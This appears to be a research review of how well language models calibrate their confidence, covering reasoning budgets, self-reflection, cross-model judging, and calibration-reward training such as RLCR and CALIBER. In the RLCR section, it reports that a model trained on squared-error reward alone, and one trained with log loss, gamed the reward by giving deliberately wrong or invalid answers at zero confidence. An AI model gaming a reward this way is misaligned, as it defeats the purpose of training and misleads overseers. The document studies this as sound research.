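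A program can guess some of the labels from wording alone. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 all the statements at once, it wrote a short program that looked for words such as "suggest" and "unlikely", and the program got 40.7% right. Three educated non-experts averaged 36.2%. A classifier with only 355 million parameters, which the researchers trained on IPCC statements outside the test set, reached 53.7%. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is 15 statements, which could also be due to chance. Still, the classifier did at least about as well as the best reasoning model without writing any reasoning, presumably because it was trained on thousands of examples of how IPCC authors use their labels.

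### Ranges that miss the truth

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models had to give an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The width of the range does measure a model's confidence in its own answer, with a narrower range meaning more confidence.

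The models were severely overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its effort level. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Two models without extended reasoning were similarly overconfident, so reasoning did not cause the overconfidence.

Reasoning effort did not significantly affect the share of ranges that contained the truth across the nine reasoning models (p = 0.25). With more effort, the ranges became wider relative to the estimates (p = 0.001), but not by enough to matter. Hobor and colleagues also cite OpenEstimate, another test of numerical estimation, in which changing the reasoning effort made little difference to six leading models.

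Effects in individual models can cancel out in an average over all nine. For each model, the next table gives the share of questions without a usable answer and the median error of the remaining estimates, as a percentage of the true value, at low, medium and high effort. Gemini 3 Pro has no result for medium effort.

| Model | No usable answer | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% → 12.0% → 13.2% | 70.6% → 39.0% → 37.3% |
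| GPT-5-mini | 33.5% → 21.2% → 22.2% | 76.5% → 69.4% → 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% → 1.5% → 1.8% | 23.6% → 22.9% → 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.0% → 10.0% → 8.5% | 24.1% → 24.1% → 24.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% → – → 0.0% | 15.9% → – → 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% → 14.5% → 0.0% | 5.9% → 25.7% → 24.2% |

GPT-5.2's median error fell by almost half between low and medium effort, even though it answered more questions. At the lowest setting, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually used up its 2,000 tokens before answering. It completed only about one question in nine, probably the easy ones, which may be why it seems to get much worse with more effort. Gemini 3 Pro also answered fewer questions at low effort.

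The researchers use this selection effect to explain why the Gemini models' and DeepSeek's stated uncertainty gave the true values more probability at low effort. It can't explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash, which answered more questions at low effort than at medium or high. Extra reasoning may have done some harm for this model, though the median error barely changed.

The wording of the questions may explain some of the overconfidence. In one published example, the model is asked for "a 95% confidence interval", which in survey research usually refers to sampling error. If 20% of 1,000 respondents choose an answer, that interval is about 2.5 percentage points either way, no matter how little the model knows about the survey. A model that read the phrase this way would give a range far too narrow to express its own uncertainty.

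Additional reasoning did not bring the ranges close to the 95% target, but Hobor and colleagues did so in most cases with conformal prediction, a statistical correction that relies on questions with known answers. They say that the ranges typically had to become two to five times as wide. By their formula, the increase is twice that, because the correction adds two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate.

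In a smaller experiment with 25 questions from each dataset, web search made the estimates worse overall. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, and its improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers deliberately chose statistics that do not appear word for word in published sources. The contrast with the near-perfect scores reported by Lacombe and colleagues makes it more likely that search helped in their study by finding the labels.

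### Making a model continue

Podolak and Verma lengthened a model's reasoning by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, a method called budget forcing. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* applied budget forcing over several rounds to questions from NonambigQA. The Brier score did not reliably improve, although it had improved steadily during the models' normal reasoning. The researchers suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

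This result can be reconciled with the large rise in AUROC that Podolak and Verma saw. They compared traces of 100 and 500 tokens, and a reasoning model would often write a few hundred tokens without any forcing. The other study began budget forcing only after the model had finished. Both results make sense if the first few hundred tokens bring out most of the useful alternatives and later tokens mostly repeat them. The two studies also used different measures, and a better ranking of answers may not improve the Brier score much if the model remains overconfident.

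More reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which accuracy fell, on average, as the number of reasoning tokens rose. In some cases the model had the correct answer, abandoned it while trying to verify it, and reasoned further to a wrong one.

Budget forcing tests self-evaluation more directly than an effort setting does, because "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider its conclusion. If reconsidering does little for calibration, a designer may not lose much by leaving it out. The evidence is indirect, since the model may attempt the question again rather than evaluate its conclusion.

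### Why long traces signal doubt

Zeng and colleagues set no limit on reasoning length and compared shorter traces with longer ones on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA. Longer traces were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most noticeably in DeepSeek-R1. ECE showed no clear trend for traces below 10,000 tokens. Above that length, it rose modestly in the smaller models, so their confidence apparently did not fall as fast as their accuracy.

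This result is compatible with the finding that larger budgets raise confidence, because a model writes more when a question is hard. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Question | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 tokens, 92% confidence | 600 tokens, 95% confidence |
| Hard | 1,500 tokens, 65% confidence | 3,000 tokens, 72% confidence |

At either budget, the question with the longer trace has the lower confidence, but both questions have higher confidence at the larger budget. Zeng and colleagues compared different questions, which corresponds to reading down a column, while a budget experiment compares the cells in a row. It would be wrong to conclude from the columns that cutting the budget would make the model more confident, because the smaller budget lowers confidence on both questions.

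*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) fits this account. As a Qwen 2.5 model worked through school mathematics problems, its measured uncertainty fell in a similar way whether its final answer was right or wrong. If a model grows more certain simply by continuing to reason, a larger reasoning budget could also raise its confidence in wrong answers. However, average uncertainty differed between right and wrong answers at some points in the traces, and the researchers used such differences to predict which answers were correct.

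Length by itself can also help with that prediction. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used output length as a confidence score for eight models on the MATH-500 problems, ranking shorter outputs as more trustworthy. AUROC was between 0.838 and 0.929. The average was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, although other researchers had claimed that length becomes informative only after a model is trained to reason. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, scored highest. According to the paper, length is useful only on tasks where it varies a good deal.

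*U-Space* (2026) found a similar association on four benchmarks, where the median reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. The distributions overlapped so much that length is a poor guide to whether any single answer is right. The ratios also pool three models, so if the least accurate model writes the most, they will make length look more informative than it is. In a separate test, the researchers kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning without adding information. This alone shifted the uncertainty estimates, which were calculated from the values of individual tokens, in opposite directions depending on how those values were combined.

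Counting tokens requires no self-evaluation, so a designer could use length as a rough estimate of confidence under versions (a) and (b) of the restriction. Version (c) would rule it out, because there would be no trace to measure. Length gives only a ranking, so the designer would have to check it against known answers to turn it into probabilities, and repeat the check for each new kind of question. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the AUROC of length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 on questions from outside the original domain, more than that of any other signal the paper measured. A drop of that size would take a typical score of 0.87 to between 0.65 and 0.79.

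The length of a reasoning trace indicates how hard a question is only when the model stops on its own. If a tight token limit cuts most traces short, or budget forcing extends them all to the same length, hard and easy questions produce traces of similar length.

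## Asking a model to criticise and rate its own answer

A designer can also ask a model, in a separate step after it answers, how likely its answer is to be correct. Kadavath and colleagues did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) with a method called P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is correct and takes the probability of "true" or "yes" as the confidence. Welch and colleagues later measured confidence the same way. Although this number comes from word probabilities, it is not a first-order estimate, because the word is a verdict on the model's own answer.

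P(True) works much better for some models than for others. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applied it to several later models on MMLU. AUROC was 0.861 for Qwen3-32B, 0.643 for Phi-3-mini and only 0.584 for Llama3-70B, although it answers most MMLU questions correctly.

### Thinking again

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Correcting an answer is harder than flagging it as doubtful, since a model can flag a possible mistake without being able to produce the right answer.

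In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) measured both abilities in three models from 2024. The models answered 187 questions about causation and 250 about whether an argument is logically valid, all with two possible answers. Pawitan and Holmes then told them, "Please think again carefully."

| Task and model | Accuracy: first → second answer | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | AUROC of keeping the answer |
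|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation, GPT-4o | 67% → 66% | 13% | 23% | 0.55 |
| Causation, GPT-4-turbo | 70% → 60% | 51% | 86% | 0.68 |
| Causation, Mistral Large 2 | 68% → 45% | 80% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Validity, GPT-4o | 62% → 66% | 12% | 30% | 0.59 |
| Validity, GPT-4-turbo | 66% → 45% | 83% | 98% | 0.58 |
| Validity, Mistral Large 2 | 68% → 33% | 98% | 99% | 0.51 |

The second answers were often worse because two of the models changed their answers too readily. Mistral reversed nearly every answer about validity, and if 68% of a set of two-way answers are right, reversing them all leaves 32% right.

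The last column, which follows from the paper's figures, treats a kept answer as high confidence and a changed one as low confidence. With only two levels, the formula for AUROC reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{share of wrong answers changed} - \text{share of right answers changed}}{2}$$

All six values are above 0.5, though Mistral's result on validity could be due to chance. Reconsidering therefore gave some information about which answers were doubtful, even when it made the answers worse. It was more informative than asking for a confidence score on the validity questions, where GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave 100% for every answer.

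However, the wording of the request strongly affected how often the models changed their answers. On the causation questions, Mistral changed 87% of its answers after the simple request, 71% when the prompt explained that double-checking was routine, and 1% when it had just stated its confidence. A request to think again may suggest that the first answer was wrong, so a model may change its answer because of the prompt as well as because it was uncertain.

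The researchers also told the models to be brief, which left them little room to reconsider. When GPT-4-turbo first worked through a structured reasoning plan, it changed only 20% of its answers about causation, and its accuracy on them rose from 71% to 76%. Its accuracy on validity still fell, from 74% to 57%.

### Looking for flaws in the reasoning

Mei and colleagues asked a model to reassess its confidence in an answer without changing the answer. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence. A fresh session of the same model then received the question, the reasoning and the answer, and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers kept the answer fixed partly because they wanted the model to examine the reasoning rather than solve the problem again.

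The experiment compared three prompts for the second stage. The neutral prompt asked the model to think about the reasoning and showed it the earlier confidence. The second prompt also showed the earlier confidence but told the model to identify flaws. The third asked for flaws and left out the earlier confidence. The next table shows the average change in ECE for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

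| Second-stage prompt | GPQA | StrategyQA | SimpleQA | All three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Better | Better | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Find flaws, earlier confidence shown | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Find flaws, earlier confidence hidden | Better | Slightly worse | Better | Better |

The effect differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, most of all on SimpleQA with the two fault-finding prompts. Claude became more overconfident, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

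All three models got one of the paper's examples wrong, a chemistry question about two reactions. The initial confidence of o3-mini was 95%. It stayed at 95% after the neutral prompt and fell to 75% and 80% after the fault-finding ones. Claude found no significant flaws in its answer and raised its confidence from 90% to 95%, whichever prompt it was given.

When o3-mini lowered its confidence to 75%, its main criticism was that the reasoning left out details of how the reactions worked. It did not find the error. When shown its earlier confidence, DeepSeek-R1 defended a claim about which hydrogen atom a reagent removes, but it called the same claim a flaw when that confidence was hidden. The claim concerned the first reaction, whose product the model had identified correctly, but the mistake was in the second reaction.

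### Better judgement or lower numbers

A model can complain about missing detail in almost any reasoning, whether or not the answer is right. Asking it to find faults might therefore lower its confidence in every answer without helping it identify the wrong ones. Lower confidence would greatly improve ECE on SimpleQA, where all the models were right less than 40% of the time and usually very confident. It could slightly worsen ECE on StrategyQA, where they were right much more often. Mei and colleagues found this pattern, but useful criticism could also have produced it.

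ECE can't distinguish between the two explanations. A critic that gave every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have an ECE of zero, like Model A in the first section, but it wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes. AUROC would show whether the second confidence ranked the same answers better, but the study did not measure it.

### A neutral second look

Zeng and colleagues tested self-reflection with a prompt close to the neutral one. The model first only answered the question. They then gave it the problem and the solution, and asked it to reflect on them and give a confidence. The table compares the resulting ECE with the ECE when the model gave its answer and confidence in a single response, for four of the six datasets.

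| Model | Type | AIME | SuperGPQA | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 0.760 → 0.422 | 0.514 → 0.474 | 0.625 → 0.515 | 0.436 → 0.287 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 0.752 → 0.289 | 0.446 → 0.382 | 0.623 → 0.506 | 0.438 → 0.389 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruct | 0.570 → 0.502 | 0.427 → 0.413 | 0.515 → 0.500 | 0.356 → 0.338 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distilled | 0.342 → 0.223 | 0.386 → 0.420 | 0.719 → 0.738 | 0.523 → 0.477 |
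| R1-Distill-32B | Distilled | 0.240 → 0.193 | 0.352 → 0.370 | 0.702 → 0.725 | 0.483 → 0.439 |
| DeepCoder-14B | RL-trained | 0.222 → 0.244 | 0.378 → 0.425 | 0.705 → 0.734 | 0.514 → 0.465 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | RL-trained | 0.183 → 0.076 | 0.298 → 0.338 | 0.624 → 0.656 | 0.442 → 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL-trained | 0.136 → 0.167 | 0.160 → 0.265 | 0.324 → 0.551 | 0.301 → 0.324 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise that self-reflection often harmed calibration on SimpleQA and generally improved it on FreshQA, perhaps because some FreshQA questions contain false premises. The type of model seems to matter at least as much as the dataset. Across all six datasets, self-reflection lowered ECE in 15 of 18 comparisons for instruct models, 7 of 12 for distilled models and 4 of 18 for RL-trained models. On SimpleQA, it improved calibration for all three instruct models and worsened it for all five reasoning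 models.

This fits the idea that a second check adds little if a model has already checked its work. Instruct models reason only briefly before answering, so the second round may be their first real chance to look for mistakes. That idea doesn't explain why reasoning models often got worse. Perhaps a finished solution looks more convincing than the hesitant reasoning that led to it.

If accuracy was the same with both prompts and the models were overconfident throughout, Qwen2.5-32B's average confidence on AIME fell from about 85% to 39%, while DeepSeek-R1's on SimpleQA rose from about 62% to 85%. These were the largest changes. Qwen2.5-32B got only about 10% of the AIME questions right, so lowering its confidence on every answer would have been enough to improve its ECE. The paper reports no AUROC for self-reflection, so it doesn't show whether the model also became better at recognising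 its mistakes.

Both studies include DeepSeek-R1. On SimpleQA, its calibration became much worse after a neutral request to reflect and better after a request to find flaws. The type of instruction may matter more than the act of reviewing the answer.

### Does the judge have to be the same model?

In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, the second session had no memory of the first, and the prompts attributed the reasoning to "the first model". Zeng and colleagues' second prompt didn't say who had written the solution. In both cases, a different model could have done the same job.

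A second pass can also help for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four ways a model can catch its own errors, all of which another model could also use: comparing several attempts, focusing its checks on particular claims, looking up a source or repeating a calculation, and following procedures learned from past failures.

To show that self-knowledge matters, a model would have to judge itself more accurately than a different model that sees the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses this test for judgments about a model's internal settings. Xiao and colleagues applied a similar test to correctness. Five models judged their own and each other's answers without special training. Each cell in the table below is the AUROC of one judge on one model's answers, with self-judgments in bold.

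| Model that answered | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Llama3.1-8B as judge | Qwen3-8B as judge | Gemma3-4B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

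Self-judgments average 0.685, and judgments of other models' answers average 0.694. Each model counts equally as judge and as author in both averages, so differences in general ability don't distort the comparison. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but it was worse at judging its own than any other model's. Mistral-7B was better at judging its own answers than other models' answers, but all four other models were better at judging Mistral's answers than it was.

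Training the judges on graded answers did not change this. After training, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama3-70B itself. Qwen2.5-72B also judged its own answers better than Llama3-70B did (0.838 against 0.784), probably because it knows more of the correct answers. Lu and colleagues likewise found that models benefited more from checks by another model family than from their own.

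Some evidence suggests that models have private information about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers predict its behaviour better than explanations from other model families do. But this doesn't show that a model can accurately judge whether its answers are correct.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) is more relevant to correctness. A model trained on self-checks written by another model family did not learn when to decline to answer, and it answered too often. The paper suggests that model families represent uncertainty differently. A simpler explanation is that the self-checks reflected what the other model knew.

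Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer the most direct evidence for private information. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activations or another model's. Over all questions, probes using the other model's activations usually did about as well. But models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, with their results matching on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so activations that predict one model's success also help to predict another's.

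The researchers therefore looked at questions that only one of the two models got right. On factual questions, probes that read the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for all three models on all three datasets. They had no advantage in mathematics. This fits the idea that a model's activations contain some private information about which facts it can recall, whereas any capable model can estimate how hard a mathematical problem is.

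The 5% probably overstates the practical value of this information. The other model's probe is at a disadvantage because signs that the other model will succeed are misleading on these questions. The probes read the activations before the model had written an answer, so the advantage did not depend on written self-criticism. A designer could train a separate probe to use any private information in the activations, without asking the model to judge itself.

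## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Most reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. "I don't know" also gets 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so a model is not penalised for reporting 99% confidence in a guess.

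Damani and colleagues made the reward depend on confidence too. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

An answer given with 99% confidence earns almost 1 if it is right and loses almost 1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

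### Why honest confidence earns the most

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model loses the squared difference between its stated confidence $q$ and the true probability $p$ that its answer is correct, so it does best by reporting $q = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Answers that are more likely to be correct therefore earn more, with a 60% chance earning 0.36 and a 30% chance earning 0.09. A guess with a 5% chance still earns slightly more than zero on average, but only if the model states a confidence of about 5%.

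The reward must include a term for being right. If it used only the squared error, an honest answer with 50% confidence would lose 0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on squared error alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its Brier score was perfect.

The choice of penalty matters as well. Log loss is another standard penalty that makes honest reports optimal. If it replaces the squared error, an honest report earns

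$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

on average. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, whereas an answer that the model knows to be wrong earns 0. An answer needs about a 65% chance of being right before it beats a deliberate mistake.

Better answers always earn more if $S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda$ for every $p$, where $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ are the penalties on a right and a wrong answer given with confidence $p$, and $\lambda$ is the reward for being right. With squared error, the difference is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1. With log loss, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite reward removes the problem completely, although $\lambda = 5$ would confine it to answers with less than about a 2% chance of being right.

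Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next draw, but it could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With log loss, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With squared error, it made real predictions, of which 34.4% were right, and its ECE was 0.02. Log loss didn't cause this behavior on ordinary questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error. The toy prompt presented the invalid answer as an option, which probably made the strategy easier to find.

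### Results on HotpotQA

For their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six datasets it had not trained on.

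RLCR was compared with four ways of getting a confidence from a model trained with RLVR. The first was to ask the model for a number. The second was to fine-tune another 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier that reads the question and the solution and predicts whether the answer is right. The third was a linear probe on the RLVR model's final-layer activations, and the fourth was the average probability of the words in its answer. The classifier is an external calibrator, which version (b) of the restriction allows.

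| Method | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: other datasets | Brier: HotpotQA | Brier: other datasets | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: other datasets | Accuracy: HotpotQA | Accuracy: other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 39.7% | 53.3% |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| RLVR, classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
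| RLVR, probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| RLVR, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 62.1% | 56.2% |

After RLVR, the model reported 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Its Brier score equaled its error rate, as it must when confidence is always 100%, and its AUROC was 0.50. ECE on HotpotQA still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model was right more often. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose.

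RLCR almost eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The classifier came close, with an ECE of 0.07. Their Brier scores, 0.21 for RLCR and 0.22 for the classifier, were only slightly better than the score of about 0.23 from giving every answer 63% confidence. The gap between the two methods was wider on the other datasets. Giving every answer a confidence equal to average accuracy would score about 0.25 there, and RLCR did better than that while the classifier did worse.

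RLCR's average results hide differences between datasets. The table below gives estimates of its average confidence on each dataset, calculated from accuracy and ECE. These estimates assume that the model was overconfident on the first three datasets and underconfident on the last two.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | AUROC: RLCR | AUROC: answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
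| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.34 | 46% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.16 | 58% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.19 | 64% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 55–67% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.20 | 66% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 61% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Accuracy ranged from 12% to 91%, but average confidence apparently stayed between about 46% and 67%. RLCR's advantage on unfamiliar questions therefore comes partly from its moderate confidence, which is never extremely far from the actual accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model's usual 100% confidence gave a much better ECE (0.09), though Damani and colleagues rightly call this a coincidence. But moderate confidence can't explain RLCR's AUROC, which was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets.

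On HotpotQA, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.72 and RLCR had 0.69, a difference within sampling error. On the other datasets, answer probability averaged 0.60 and RLCR averaged 0.68. Answer probability did better than RLCR on both sets of maths problems, but no better than chance on the two sets of factual questions.

RLCR also worked on other models. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, against 0.38 with RLVR, and 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, against 0.36.

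### Results in mathematics

Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems. Its uncertainty analyses were generic, so the researchers trained a second version that first learned from 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. The maths columns show average results across three test sets, and the columns for other datasets show averages across five non-mathematical ones.

| Method | ECE: maths | ECE: other datasets | Brier: maths | Brier: other datasets | AUROC: maths | AUROC: other datasets | Accuracy: maths | Accuracy: other datasets |
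|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| RLVR, classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| RLVR, classifier trained on squared error | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| RLVR, probe | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| RLVR, answer probability | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 72.9% | 52.5% |
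| RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 72.7% | 50.9% |
| RLCR after example analyses | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 72.2% | 43.8% |

Here a separate classifier identified wrong answers much better than plain RLCR did. Outside mathematics, the classifier trained on squared error was also nearly as well calibrated as RLCR, so RLCR does not always have the large advantage it had after training on HotpotQA.

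With the example analyses, RLCR matched the classifiers in mathematics, but accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then entered an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8% but made calibration somewhat worse.

### Does the written analysis help?

Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons why RLCR generalised well. The first, and the only one that involves written self-evaluation, is that reasoning about uncertainty may improve the confidence estimate. The second is that the model's confidence has to keep adapting during training as its answers improve, which may make it more robust. The third is that a model that both solves problems and judges its answers can use the same internal representations for both tasks.

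To test it, the researchers told the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA to skip the analysis, and told the RLVR model to write one.

| Model | Analysis | Tokens on HotpotQA | HotpotQA: Brier | ECE | Other datasets: Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| RLVR | Yes | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
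| RLVR | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without the analysis, RLCR kept about 88% of its improvement in Brier score over RLVR on HotpotQA (RLVR scored 0.37, and RLCR scored 0.23 without the analysis and 0.21 with it) and 80% on the other datasets. It kept about the same share of the improvement in ECE, and accuracy barely changed. The reward evidently matters much more than the analysis, although the analysis helped both models.

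The test removed the analysis only after training. A model trained without analyses might have learned to do without them, or writing them during training might have taught the RLCR model something it still used when it no longer wrote them. The test also leaves out AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Another experiment suggests that the analysis contains little that a capable model couldn't infer from the solution. The researchers trained some classifiers to predict correctness from RLVR outputs, and others from RLCR outputs that included the analysis but not the confidence. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion, classifiers trained on either type of output did about equally well.

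One of the paper's examples shows how this is possible. The question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the paragraphs don't give it. The RLVR model presents "American" as fact. The RLCR model's output mentions his French and Italian films and the lack of direct evidence, then gives "French" with 40% confidence. Most of this is already in its reasoning, and the analysis largely repeats it. The repeated points are about the evidence, not the model, so they count as object-level reasoning. The model's confidence also varied more between different solutions to a question than between repeated analyses of the same solution.

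Damani and colleagues also used the squared-error reward to train the RLVR model's analysis and confidence, but not its reasoning or answer. This model wrote analyses and could use its own representations, yet on unfamiliar datasets it did no better than the separate classifier (AUROC 0.57 against 0.58, ECE 0.25 against 0.24). RLCR's advantage therefore seems to depend on learning to answer and to estimate confidence together. The researchers also suggest that a model may be a poor starting point after RLVR because its outputs have become less varied.

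### Confidence before and after thinking

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The reward compares the first number with the model's success rate over its attempts at that question, and the second with whether the particular answer is right. The required format has no separate analysis of uncertainty, though a model could still comment on itself in its reasoning.

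CALIBER trained a 7-billion and a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using both its own method and a version of RLCR that also had no separate analysis. The arrows go from RLCR's results to those for CALIBER's later confidence.

| Questions | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.092 → 0.028 | 0.753 → 0.806 | 0.029 → 0.022 | 0.807 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.149 → 0.093 | 0.601 → 0.585 | 0.130 → 0.025 | 0.618 → 0.731 |
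| TriviaQA | 0.161 → 0.082 | 0.814 → 0.809 | 0.144 → 0.111 | 0.808 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 → 0.296 | 0.655 → 0.669 | 0.437 → 0.399 | 0.670 → 0.673 |

CALIBER had the lower ECE in all eight comparisons but ranked answers clearly better in only three. The large gain for the 30B model on GPQA comes mostly from higher accuracy, which was 58% with CALIBER and 43% with RLCR, while average confidence was similar. The researchers used the test questions to choose each method's best checkpoint for the maths results, so the results on the other datasets are more trustworthy.

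When trained to give a confidence only before reasoning, the 30B model had an ECE of 0.023 on maths but an AUROC of 0.508, much like Model A in the first section. With CALIBER, reasoning informed the 7B model's final confidence, but the adjustment was modest. On unfamiliar datasets, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points after reasoning that led to a right answer and fell by 3.6 points after reasoning that led to a wrong one.

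To test whether each number needs its own target, the researchers swapped the two targets. The swapped version did about as well on maths at 7B, but its ECE was higher on all three other datasets at both sizes. At 30B, the swapped version also spent much longer in the first stage of training, which may account for some of the difference.

### Models that rarely give low numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually outputs. Wang and colleagues, who found that small reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 50%, argue that this habit limits methods such as RLCR. Suppose the model states the confidence value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value and $J$ is the average over all values, training pushes the model towards $c_i$ with a strength of

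$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

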